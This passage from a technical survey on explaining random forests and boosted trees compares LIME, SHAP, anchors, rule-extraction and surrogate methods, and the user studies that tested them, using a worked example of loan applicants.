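A forest can also supply rules. Haddouchi and Berrado reviewed 59 papers on interpreting random forests, and two of the methods they list resemble anchors. One of them, LionForests, by Mollas and colleagues, takes the paths the input follows, keeps enough of them to secure a majority vote, and combines their tests into one rule. For applicant 111, the paths through T1 and T3 are enough. T1 tests income, and if T3 tests the loan first, the rule is "income and repaid loan". The rule has no exceptions because, whenever it holds, those two trees outvote the third.

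The other method, by Amoukou and Brunel, allows exceptions but measures them on real data. It looks for the smallest set of features that, when fixed at the input's values, keeps the decision the same with a probability of at least, say, 0.9. To estimate this probability, it sends the input through the forest and follows both branches wherever a tree tests a feature outside the set. It then finds the training examples that reach the same leaves and counts how many have the same outcome. To limit the search, it considers only the ten features the forest tests most often, which leaves 1,024 possible sets.

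This avoids the mixed rows of the anchors sampler. In the earlier example where everyone with a repaid loan also had an income, the sampler measured a precision of only 2/3 for "repaid loan", but an estimate from real records would be close to 1. The method can also explain other kinds of model, because the forest only estimates the probability and can be trained on any model's predictions.

Several sets may qualify, so Amoukou and Brunel also report how often each feature appears among them. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, applicant 111 has two qualifying sets, "income and repaid loan" and "income and collateral". Income scores 1, and the other two features score 1/2 each. Unlike a single anchor, these scores show that income is indispensable and the other two are not.

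Their minimal rules, the Sufficient Rules described in the section on anchors, widen these fixed values into ranges. In the comparison on 20-tree forests, Sufficient Rules covered more unseen cases than anchors did: 30 percent against 23 on criminal records, 41 against 31 on health data, and 76 against 74 on employee data. On the employee data, both kinds of rule were right 95 percent of the time, and anchors were shorter on average, with 0.82 conditions against 1.15. An average below one means that some anchors had no conditions and so explained nothing, which is partly why the average was lower. The longest anchor had 21 conditions, compared with nine for the longest Sufficient Rule.

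Amoukou and Brunel also tested how well their method, SHAP and LIME find the features that matter for a prediction. They generated data with 100 features in which the sign of the fifth decides whether the outcome is the sum of the first two features or of the third and fourth, so three features matter for each input. Their method found 99 percent of these, SHAP 73 percent and LIME 50 percent. When the third and fourth features determined the outcome, SHAP still rated the first two higher on average. The fifth feature varies in part of SHAP's calculation, and whenever it does, the first two matter again. For the same reason, collateral gets 1/24 for applicant 111, whose score would not change without it.

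MAPLE keeps LIME's linear formula but uses a forest to choose the neighbourhood. It fits the formula to real training examples and gives more weight to those that often share a leaf with the input. Leaves are narrow along features that strongly affect the outcome and wide along features that don't, so two applicants can count as neighbours even if they differ greatly in an irrelevant feature. LIME's kernel, by contrast, treats a change of bin the same way for every feature. But because MAPLE's formula is linear, it cannot express that collateral matters only when the applicant has no repaid loan.

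### Do the methods agree on real forests?

Recent comparisons mostly find SHAP more stable than LIME on tree ensembles. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found this for random forests on most of its data sets, and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found it for random forests and three kinds of boosted trees. In the second paper, LIME's stability also depended on the ensemble. On the paper's index, where 1 is perfectly stable, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest, 0.71 for CatBoost, 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for LightGBM on German credit data. The type of model matters even more outside the tree family. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compared XGBoost with a neural network and concluded that LIME's stability depends heavily on the classifier, and SHAP's less so.

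TreeSHAP involves no sampling, so it has a built-in advantage in any test that repeats the same explanation. Its speed is a clearer benefit. In the previous section's tests on boosted trees, SHAP was far faster than LIME and anchors.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared LIME with several versions of SHAP on random forests. SHAP gave more similar explanations for similar inputs on three of four real data sets, and LIME did better on the fourth, German credit. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP gave very similar results, so Ayad and colleagues recommend TreeSHAP because it is faster.

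LIME and SHAP agreed less often than some of the results suggest. Most pairs of methods shared nine of their ten top features on the census data, but that dataset had only 11 features, so any two lists of ten must share at least nine. On the German credit data, which had 23 features, LIME and SHAP shared six of their top ten, whereas two random lists would share about four. A bank that switched from one method to the other would therefore give many applicants different reasons for its decisions.

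Ayad and colleagues also advise against LIME when the data contain irrelevant features, because LIME overrated such features in tests on artificial data. This advice is less well founded, because their benchmark assigned importance according to how the data were generated. It even assigned importance to an unnecessary feature because it was correlated with a necessary one. A faithful explanation has to reflect how the forest uses the features, which may differ from how the data were generated.

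Anchors are harder to compare with SHAP because they select features for a different purpose. Bodria and colleagues explained an XGBoost model's prediction that a person earns at most 50,000 dollars. SHAP's leading features were age, family relationship and weekly hours, while the anchor used education and marital status. Both explanations can be right, because if people with that education and marital status almost always get the same prediction, the anchor can leave out age even if age lowered this person's score.

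### Choosing a method

If the trees are unavailable, or are only one step in a longer process, the options are LIME, KernelSHAP and anchors. For tabular data, KernelSHAP is a safer source of weights than LIME because it doesn't hide thresholds inside bins. LIME is still useful for text and for teams that need a short formula in terms they choose.

Someone who wants weights and has access to the trees has little reason to use LIME. Interventional TreeSHAP is faster, has no sampling error for a given background sample, and produces values that add up to the model's actual output. The user still has to choose that sample and should report it, because an applicant's values depend on whether the applicant is compared with all applicants or only with approved ones.

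Someone who wants to predict other decisions needs a rule, not weights of either kind. Anchors give a short rule, and Sufficient Rules are a good alternative when there are enough real records. If even rare exceptions matter, a solver can check the rule. If an applicant wants to know what to change, the bank can start without any of these methods by changing one or two values, running the forest again and reporting the new decision.

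## How can one get an overview of a whole forest?

A loan officer who understands one of the forest's decisions may still want to know how the forest works in general. A local explanation can be short and faithful because it covers so little. In the example forest, the anchor "no repaid loan and no collateral" is correct for every applicant it covers, but it covers only a quarter of all applicants. A short explanation of the whole forest has to cover everyone, so unless the forest is very simple, the explanation must be wrong about some applicants or leave something out. For example, "grant the loan to anyone with a steady income" is wrong about applicant 100.

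A description that is faithful everywhere would also be faithful around each input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in the LIME paper that the reverse does not hold, because the features that decide one prediction may matter little elsewhere. In the anchors paper, they add that a simple imitation of a whole model can mislead people because it doesn't show them where it fails.

One can get an overview either by combining local explanations until they cover most cases or by building one simple model that imitates the whole forest.

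### Averaging LIME's weights

The obvious way to combine LIME's explanations is to average their weights. The table shows these averages for the example forest, assuming all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and LIME uses its default kernel width.

| Applicant | Income | Repaid loan | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 110 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| 101 | 0.48 | −0.33 | 0.19 |
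| 100 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 011 | −0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 010 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| 001 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.19 |
| 000 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The average weights are all zero, although the forest uses every feature. Each weight describes the effect of the applicant's own value for a feature, so the positive weight for an applicant with an income cancels the equal negative weight for one without. Averaging the sizes of the weights avoids this cancellation and ranks the features sensibly, but these averages, in the last row, don't show whether an income helps or hurts.

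Averaging separately over applicants with and without an income would restore the direction, but it would still hide how the features interact. Collateral changes the forest's score only for applicants without a repaid loan, and no average of single-feature weights can show that.

### Picking a few explanations to read

Instead of averaging the explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing the user a few well-chosen ones. Their procedure, *submodular pick*, starts by explaining every record in a data set. It puts the sizes of the weights in a matrix, with a row for each record i and a column for each feature j, and gives each feature an overall importance:

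I_j = √( Σ_i |w_ij| )

A set V of explanations then has the coverage

c(V) = sum of I_j over every feature j with a nonzero weight in at least one explanation in V

The user sets a budget B, which is the number of explanations they are willing to read. The procedure then searches for the set of B explanations with the highest coverage. Each feature counts only once toward coverage, so a second explanation with the same features as the first does not increase it.

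Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the procedure is greedy and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most. This works well because coverage is *submodular*, which means that the coverage an explanation would add can only shrink or stay the same as the set grows. The greedy set therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage for the same budget.

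The method suits text, where different documents contain different words, but it can fail on a table with few columns. If LIME lists all three features of the example forest, every explanation covers all of them, so the first pick is arbitrary and the second adds nothing. If LIME lists only the two features with the largest weights, all eight explanations contain income and the repaid loan, and no selection of explanations can show that the forest uses collateral. The method is also slow for large data sets, since 10,000 records take more than eight hours at three seconds per explanation.

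Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on choosing between two forests that look equally good, a task for which an overview matters. They added ten artificial features to data on book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10 percent of the examples of one class and 20 percent of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10 percent of each class, so a forest that relied on it would do worse there. They repeatedly trained pairs of 30-tree forests until a pair's validation accuracies were within 0.1 percent of each other and its test accuracies differed by at least 5 percent.

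A simulated user read B explanations for each forest and distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them. The user then counted how many validation predictions depended on the distrusted features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME and submodular pick than with any other combination of methods. The advantage over randomly chosen LIME explanations was largest when the user read only a few explanations.

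This is good evidence that the picked explanations bring suspicious features to light. But the simulated user recognized every artificial feature with certainty, and a real developer may see nothing wrong with a misleading feature. (The next section covers tests with people.)

### Picking a few anchors

For anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues changed what the procedure tries to cover. It selects the rules that together apply to as many validation records as possible, whichever features they contain. In the example forest, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common, it picks these:

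| Pick | Anchor | Prediction | Newly covered applicants | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No steady income | no | 011, 010, 001, 000 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Income and repaid loan | yes | 111, 110 | 3/4 |
| 3 | Income and collateral | yes | 101 | 7/8 |
| 4 | No repaid loan and no collateral | no | 100 | 1 |

The four rules reproduce the forest's class for every applicant, so here the local explanations combine into a complete and exact overview. Someone who stops after two rules knows the outcome for three quarters of applicants but hasn't learned that collateral matters, because it affects only the two kinds of applicant those rules leave out, 101 and 100.

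The greedy choice puts common cases first. If applicants like applicant 100 made up only 2 percent of the bank's records, their rule would come last, and with a large forest and a small budget the user would never see it. A developer looking for rare faults needs a different selection, such as one that starts with the rejected applicants.

On the recidivism data, a single anchor for the 400 boosted trees covered 4.8 percent of test cases on average, while ten picked anchors covered about half. Ten anchors of average coverage could reach 48 percent only if none of them overlapped, so the procedure chose well. At the same precision, picked anchors also covered more cases than picked LIME explanations, but neither method was clearly ahead with randomly chosen explanations. As before, LIME reached that precision only with a cutoff tuned on the test data.

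If ten rules cover half of the cases, the unexplained half may include a whole class. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) observed in *CFIRE* that, for many models, some classes get no rule if the user sets the number of anchors too low.

### Merging local rules

Picking a set of rules leaves each rule unchanged, but merging rules can often shorten the set. In the example forest, "income and repaid loan" and "income and collateral" both predict approval. Joining them into "income, and either a repaid loan or collateral" is exact. Keeping only the condition they share gives "income", which is shorter and covers more applicants but is wrong about applicant 100. Anyone merging rules has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

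*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes this "local-first" approach. It arranges the local explanations in a hierarchy and selects from it a collection that covers all the original ones. Collections score higher if they imitate the model well and lower if they have many or long rules. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) developed GLocalX, which merges local rules step by step into more general ones. The merged rules are meant to imitate the model and, where possible, replace it.

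*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) raises an objection to merging local explanations. Methods usually generate each one independently, so explanations of similar inputs may be inconsistent, which makes the merged result hard to understand or trust. Anchors, for instance, can vary between runs even on the same input, so a merged set of rules can depend on which anchors the software happened to return.

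CFIRE, the method of Müller and colleagues, avoids some of this by taking only the choice of features from the local explanations. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It runs LIME, or another method that gives weights, on every example that the model puts in the class, and notes which features have more than a negligible weight.
2. It looks for sets of features that are often important together. To keep their number manageable, it drops a set if some further feature was important in all the same examples.
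3. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the examples concerned. If the box contains examples of other classes, a small decision tree cuts it into smaller boxes.
4. It greedily selects boxes until they cover the class, and prints each box as a rule.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 data sets, with 50 neural networks for each. They compared it with greedily picked anchors, using F1, a score that falls if the rules are often wrong or often fail to apply. With the same number of rules, CFIRE did better on 13 data sets, although on five of these the difference was within the spread between networks. With no limit on the number of rules, anchors did better than CFIRE on eight data sets but used up to three times as many rules.

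In one example on blood donors, CFIRE produced two rules with a precision of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.84. Anchors produced five rules with a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.89. CFIRE's rules were shorter and more often right where they applied, but they left more donors without a prediction. Unlike the networks, a forest does not have smooth outputs, so the ranking might be different for forests.

### One simple model for the whole forest

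A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the whole forest, without using local explanations. A developer runs the forest on the training records, then trains the surrogate on the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes. The agreement between the two models on new records measures how closely the surrogate imitates the forest.

The best linear surrogate for the example forest's score is A/2 + B/3 + C/6. LIME fits the same formula for applicant 111 without a kernel, because weighting all inputs equally makes its surrogate for this forest global. The coefficients have the same sizes as the averaged LIME weights, but they also show the direction of each input's effect. The formula can't express that collateral matters only when the applicant has no repaid loan.

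A tree with a linear formula in each leaf can. It needs a single test for the example forest:

- With a repaid loan, the score is 1/3 + 2A/3.
- Without a repaid loan, the score is A/3 + C/3.

These two formulas give the exact score of all eight kinds of applicant, and anyone can read from them when collateral counts.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, build such trees for large models. Their method first fits one linear formula to the model's outputs on all the data. It then searches for the cut that lets two formulas, one on each side, fit best, and repeats the search on each side. It stops cutting where a linear formula fits well. Finally, it prunes the tree and uses the lasso to drop unimportant terms from the formulas.

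The method was tested on boosted trees trained on 25,000 simulated records, in which one feature had a curved effect and others interacted. A single linear formula had an R² of 0.27 against the boosted trees' outputs. A tree three tests deep, with a separate formula in each of its eight leaves, had an R² of 0.83. K-LIME, which forms its clusters without taking the model into account, reached 0.62 to 0.68 with eight clusters. On real data about loan defaults, the tree method reached 0.75 and K-LIME reached 0.56 to 0.59.

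Looking at the model's outputs before dividing the data clearly helps, but the resulting overview is long. Eight formulas with six features each have up to 48 coefficients together, and a reader has to compare them across leaves to see what changes.

### Rules taken from the trees

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is already an if-then rule, so one can also build an overview by selecting paths. Three paths from the example forest are enough if the reader goes through them in order and stops at the first that applies:

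1. No steady income: refuse.
2. Steady income and a repaid loan: grant.
3. No repaid loan and no collateral: refuse.
4. Otherwise: grant.

The list reproduces all eight decisions. It has two fewer conditions than the set of four anchors, because the word "otherwise" replaces the anchor "income and collateral". Applicant 101 gets a loan under the last line, and the reader has to work out what the earlier lines exclude to see why.

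*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes how two well-known methods select rules. One of them, inTrees, collects the forest's paths and drops redundant conditions. It then builds an ordered list like the one above by repeatedly adding the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favor of rules that cover more records and have fewer conditions. It measures error against the true outcomes, so the list is not guaranteed to reproduce the forest's predictions.

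SIRUS extracts rules that recur across trees. The version that Mairhöfer and colleagues used grows a new forest on the predictions of the old one and allows splits only at certain quantiles, so different trees often contain the same path. It keeps the most frequent paths as rules and adds up their weighted outputs. Rules that recur are less likely to be due to chance in one sample, but this selection can miss a rare pattern that determines a few predictions.

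*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) uses a solver to select, from all the paths in the trees, the rules that best meet criteria chosen by the user, such as accuracy or coverage. One rule for a census model predicts an income above $50,000 for people aged 28 to 60 who have capital gains above about $7,000 and work at most 89 hours a week. Hardly anyone works more than 89 hours a week, so the last condition is probably left over from the tree that contained the path.

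### A comparison of twelve methods

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve ways of turning a random forest into a simpler model. The table groups them by what they produce.

| Methods | Result | Reads the forest's own trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One linear formula | No |
| OC-CART, CTree, MOB | One tree with a constant in each leaf | No |
| SLIM, GUIDE | One tree with a linear formula in each leaf | No |
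| SIRUS, Node Harvest, RuleFit | A weighted collection of rules | No |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules | Yes |
| MRT | The tree that most resembles the others in the forest | Yes |
| ART | A new tree, built to resemble the forest's trees | Yes |

SLIM is a later version of the method by Hu and colleagues. The methods that don't use the trees themselves learn only from the forest's predictions.

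The researchers used 11 simulated settings, eight for predicting a number and three for predicting a class, and repeated each 100 times. They also used 67 real data sets, 28 for numbers and 39 for classes, with ten-fold cross-validation. Each forest had 500 trees. Where possible, each leaf of a simple model had to contain at least 10 percent of the training records, which limits a tree to about nine tests.

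They measured four main things:

- how far the simple model's predictions differ from the forest's on new data
- how far the features it tests differ from those that the forest's trees test
- how many tests, conditions or coefficients it contains
- how well it predicts the true outcomes

In the simulations, the researchers also knew which features affect the outcome and which are noise, so they could check which kind each method used.

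No method was best at everything. When the forests predicted numbers, SLIM matched their predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real data sets. The linear model was among the three best on 14, which suggests that many of these forests had learned a nearly linear relationship. When the forests predicted classes, inTrees had the best average rank, followed by CTree and OC-CART. This is surprising because inTrees, unlike the other two, fits its rules to the true outcomes rather than to the forest's predictions.

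The lengths varied widely despite the common limit. In the simulations, ART used two to five tests, and most other trees and rule lists used fewer than ten. SIRUS used 14 or 15 conditions, and Node Harvest used up to 103. MRT, which takes a whole tree from the forest, reached 671. SLIM's count is too low because it leaves out the coefficients in the leaves.

The winners depend partly on which methods were included in each test. Six of the twelve methods, including SLIM and SIRUS, were included only in the tests with numbers. Node Harvest failed on 15 of the 28 real data sets. The main results are also ranks, which show which imitation was best but not whether it was good. Finally, it is unclear how complicated the forests were. Mairhöfer and colleagues report a minimum node size of 10 percent of the training records, which normally keeps trees small, yet some of the trees that MRT selected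 had hundreds of splits.

### Matching predictions with different features

The most important result of the comparison is that a simple model can match a forest's predictions without using the same features.

In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, and 18 other features had no effect. RuleFit imitated the forest's predictions best but used quite different features. In two of the settings with numbers, the features MRT tested were the closest to the forest's, but its predictions were the furthest away. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that close agreement on predictions does not justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's.

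This can easily happen when features are correlated. Suppose that every past applicant with collateral owned a home, and no applicant without collateral did. A surrogate could test home ownership wherever the forest tests collateral and still match the forest's prediction for every applicant in the bank's records. But it could then predict a refusal for a tenant with valuable shares as collateral, even though the forest would approve the loan. Worse, the bank might conclude from the surrogate that its forest discriminates against tenants.

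A model can also use the same features as the forest without explaining it faithfully. The measure compares only which features the models test, not their thresholds or how the features combine. In a simulation with only two features, ten methods got a perfect score because they used both.

Mairhöfer and colleagues prefer methods that find the features with a real effect and avoid noise features. In a simulation with eight real features and 92 noise features, Node Harvest typically found seven of the eight and used no noise features, while MRT used all 100. Node Harvest is clearly better for learning about the data. But a forest tries randomly chosen features at each split, so it may well use noise features too. If it does, a summary that leaves them out describes the data better than it describes the forest.

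### How many rules does it take?

The table gives results from *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) for random forests and boosted trees, with 50 to 250 trees per ensemble, trained on 23 data sets. It shows the rules' average agreement with the ensemble's predicted class on new records, and the average number of rules.

| Method | Forests: agreement | Forests: rules | Boosted trees: agreement | Boosted trees: rules |
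|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 91.6% | 20.0 | 91.0% | 14.5 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 90.9% | 35.8 | 92.0% | 25.7 |
| inTrees | 88.2% | 14.9 | 86.5% | 13.7 |
| DefragTrees | 76.2% | 3.2 | 72.9% | 3.3 |

Three rules are too few for most of these ensembles. With about 15 rules, agreement on forests rises by 12 percentage points. RCProb raises it by another three points, but its rules are longer, so counting rules understates the added complexity. Its lists for forests contain 112 conditions on average, compared with 43 for inTrees.

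RuleCOSI+ merges the rules of the trees pair by pair and removes conditions that seem unnecessary. RCProb, Obregon's revision of it, is mainly meant to give the rules better probabilities. RuleCOSI+ calculates these from the training records that a rule covers, so a rule that is right about all five of its records gets a probability of 100 percent. It gave probabilities above 99 percent for 70 percent of new records, compared with 35 percent for RCProb, although the two were about equally accurate. A reader who sees such a high probability next to a rule would trust the rule too much.

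At 92 percent agreement, a bank that used the rules to explain its forest's decisions would give about one applicant in twelve the reasons for a decision the forest did not make. Obregon also included an ordinary decision tree, trained on the true outcomes without the ensemble. For random forests, he found no significant difference between this tree and RCProb in agreement with the forest. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because both models learned the same patterns from the same data. An agreement score is more informative when reported with the score of such a tree.

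*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows that a very short model can lose little accuracy. The method chooses a fixed number of rules from a set of boosted trees and gives each rule a weight. Earlier methods had to follow a path down to its leaf, but this one can end a rule anywhere along the path, so it can take a short rule from a deep tree. The extracted rules had an R² about 50 percent higher than those of the best earlier method with trees of depth seven, and about 8 percent higher with trees of depth three.

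Over 25 data sets, ten rules extracted from a tree ensemble typically kept about nine-tenths of its R². With data from a household survey, 500 boosted trees, which amount to 32,000 rules, predicted income with an R² of 0.55. Ten extracted rules had an R² of 0.50, while a single tree with four leaves had 0.28. With data on intensive care patients, 1,000 trees predicted length of stay with an R² of 0.32, and ten rules reached 0.31. A doctor can use those ten rules as a scorecard. For instance, having 22 or more different diagnosis codes adds 1.86 days to the estimate, and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85 days.

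These figures measure accuracy, not faithfulness, because Liu and colleagues fitted the weights to the true outcomes. For hospital stays, both models leave about two thirds of the variation unexplained, so they can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about many patients. The ten rules are a poor explanation of the 1,000 trees unless someone checks that the two agree, but they may be a good replacement. A hospital that used the scorecard itself would have no black box to explain.

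### Comparing the two routes

The table puts the main results together.

| Overview | Model | Length | Share of cases covered | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked anchors (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Boosted trees, recidivism data | 10 rules | about 50% | about 95% of covered cases |
| RCProb (Obregon) | Random forests, 23 data sets | 20 rules | 100% | 92% |
| DefragTrees (Obregon) | Random forests, 23 data sets | 3 rules | 100% | 76% |
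| Tree with linear formulas (Hu and colleagues) | Boosted trees, simulated data | 8 formulas | 100% | R² of 0.83 |
| Extracted rules (Liu and colleagues) | Boosted trees, 25 data sets | 10 rules | 100% | not measured |

The anchors look most faithful only because they leave out the difficult half of the cases. The recidivism model was trained on balanced classes, so a user who guessed the remaining cases at random would be right on about half of them, and on about 72 percent of all cases. The rule lists do better overall because they always give an answer. But users know which cases the anchors leave open, and they cannot tell which 8 percent of a rule list's answers are wrong.

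Beyond that, the numbers don't show which route is better. They come from different models and data, and none of the studies in the table tried both routes on the same forest. An R² for a score also cannot be converted into a rate of agreement on classes. The item counts aren't comparable either, because a rule with one condition and a formula with six coefficients each count as one item.

A bank can combine an overview with explanations of individual decisions. It can use a short rule list as the overview, run the list and the forest on all past applicants, and mark the applicants on whom they disagree. Anchors or an exact method can then explain the forest's decisions for these applicants, which the overview gets wrong.

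## Do these explanations help people?

An explanation or overview of a forest can be faithful without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have so far tested LIME, anchors and similar methods on people for this reason, but they have measured different things. Some asked people to predict a model's output, choose the better of two models, or find a flaw in one. Others checked whether people made better decisions with the model's help. Many also asked how much people trusted the model or liked the explanation.

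An explanation that helps on one measure may not help on another. A loan officer may learn to predict the forest's output without getting better at spotting applicants who will default. Trust is especially hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines it as perceived confidence in a system's competence and lists it separately from users' performance. A rise in trust is not a benefit in itself, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust.

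### Finding a bad model with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people for the 2016 LIME paper. Two used the newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism, whose message headers reveal the answer. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version with many of the misleading words removed. The classifier trained on the original posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent versus 88.6 percent) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3 percent versus 69.0 percent).

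In the first experiment, crowd workers without expertise in machine learning saw up to six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method of finding important words, and submodular pick with a random choice of posts, using a group of 100 workers for each of the four combinations. All four groups were good at choosing the cleaned classifier, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best. No group saw the posts without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same data and still missed its serious problems.

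Other workers then tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it separately without each person's words. Five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages improved, more so with submodular pick than with randomly chosen posts. A round took each person 3.6 minutes on average.

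In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Being asked twice may have made some students think harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

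None of these models was a forest. The text classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, and the image classifier was a logistic regression on features from a neural network. The flaws were also easy to recognize in an explanation, because "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with atheism and snow is not part of a wolf. But in a model trained on a table of loan applicants, a flaw can look like a sensible reason, such as an income range.

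### Predicting a model's output with anchors

For the 2018 anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output on new cases. Their 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each student worked with the adult data on incomes and the recidivism data on released prisoners, and saw LIME explanations for one and anchors for the other. (The paper does not specify which model the students had to predict.)

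The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and then two. At each stage they predicted the model's output on ten random cases, with the option to answer "I don't know". Precision in the table is the share of their predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult: precision | Adult: coverage | Adult: seconds | Recidivism: precision | Recidivism: coverage | Recidivism: seconds |
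|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Students with anchors answered faster in every comparison and skipped more cases. They were usually at least as precise as students with LIME, but after two explanations on the adult data, students with LIME were slightly more precise (89.9 percent against 87.4). Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. In that same comparison, this share is 71 percent with LIME and 54 percent with anchors, and both groups got about 8 percent wrong. On the recidivism data, both groups got somewhat under half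 right, but students with LIME got 17 percent wrong and students with anchors got 2 percent wrong.

The coverage figures are consistent with 13 students per group, or 130 questions, so LIME's small advantage on the adult data amounts to two or three answers. The results suggest that people apply anchors faster and more cautiously, but the sample is too small to rank the methods where their results are close. Each student also saw only one or two explanations per data set, and other examples might have given different results. When LIME users saw a second explanation on the recidivism data, their precision fell from 98.1 to 72.9 percent.

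In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. The other two thought they were more precise with LIME but had done better with anchors.

### A stricter test of prediction

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out two weaknesses in that design. Students who can skip cases may score well with a rule that applies to very few of them. They can also predict a model's output by guessing the true answer, because the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore required an answer for every case and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions.

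The study tested 32 undergraduates with five explanation methods, on text and on the adult data. The model for the adult data was a small neural network. In one test, students saw 16 of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In another test, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input.

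On the tabular adult data, students' accuracy without explanations was about 71 percent across both tests combined. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6, so the true effect could be zero. On film reviews, neither method raised accuracy by more than two points. The only clear improvement came from LIME on the adult data, and the uncertainty there is too large to conclude that LIME beats anchors.

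The results conflict less with the earlier study than they first appear to, because knowing when an anchor does not apply is little help to someone who has to answer anyway. In one example, the anchor for a positive film review was the single word "bittersweet", which Hase and Bansal changed to "teary", leaving students with no rule to apply. A loan officer's situation is closer to the one in the anchors study if they can run the forest in doubtful cases, and closer to the one in Hase and Bansal's if they must answer a customer immediately.

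Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. This is a problem for studies that rely on asking people which explanation they prefer.

### Rules or weights for tabular data

In a larger study, *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) varied the format of the explanation. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes, and explained each network with a global surrogate, either a small decision tree or a linear formula. The study therefore tested neither LIME nor anchors. They ensured that both surrogates agreed with the network on 90 percent of the cases shown. The 340 participants predicted the network's output, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

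| Data | Tree in view | Tree from memory | Weights in view | Weights from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | no clear difference from in view |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | no clear difference from memory | 72.3% |

For mushrooms, where the attributes combine in less linear ways, people did better with the tree in view than with the weights. For wine, they remembered the weights better than the tree. When they had to change one attribute of a wine to change the network's prediction, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with the weights and 26.8 percent with the tree. The surrogate tree shows exact thresholds, but these may differ from the values at which the network's prediction changes.

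Every participant in this study saw explanations in one format or a mixture of both, so the study compares formats and does not show whether an explanation is better than none. It also leaves out many ordinary users, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, almost half of those who took it. *CoAX* (2026), another study of explanations for tabular data, kept 335 participants and excluded 165 for the same reason.

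People also disagree about rule-based explanations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called them useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand and lacked reasoning.

### Fraud analysts and a random forest

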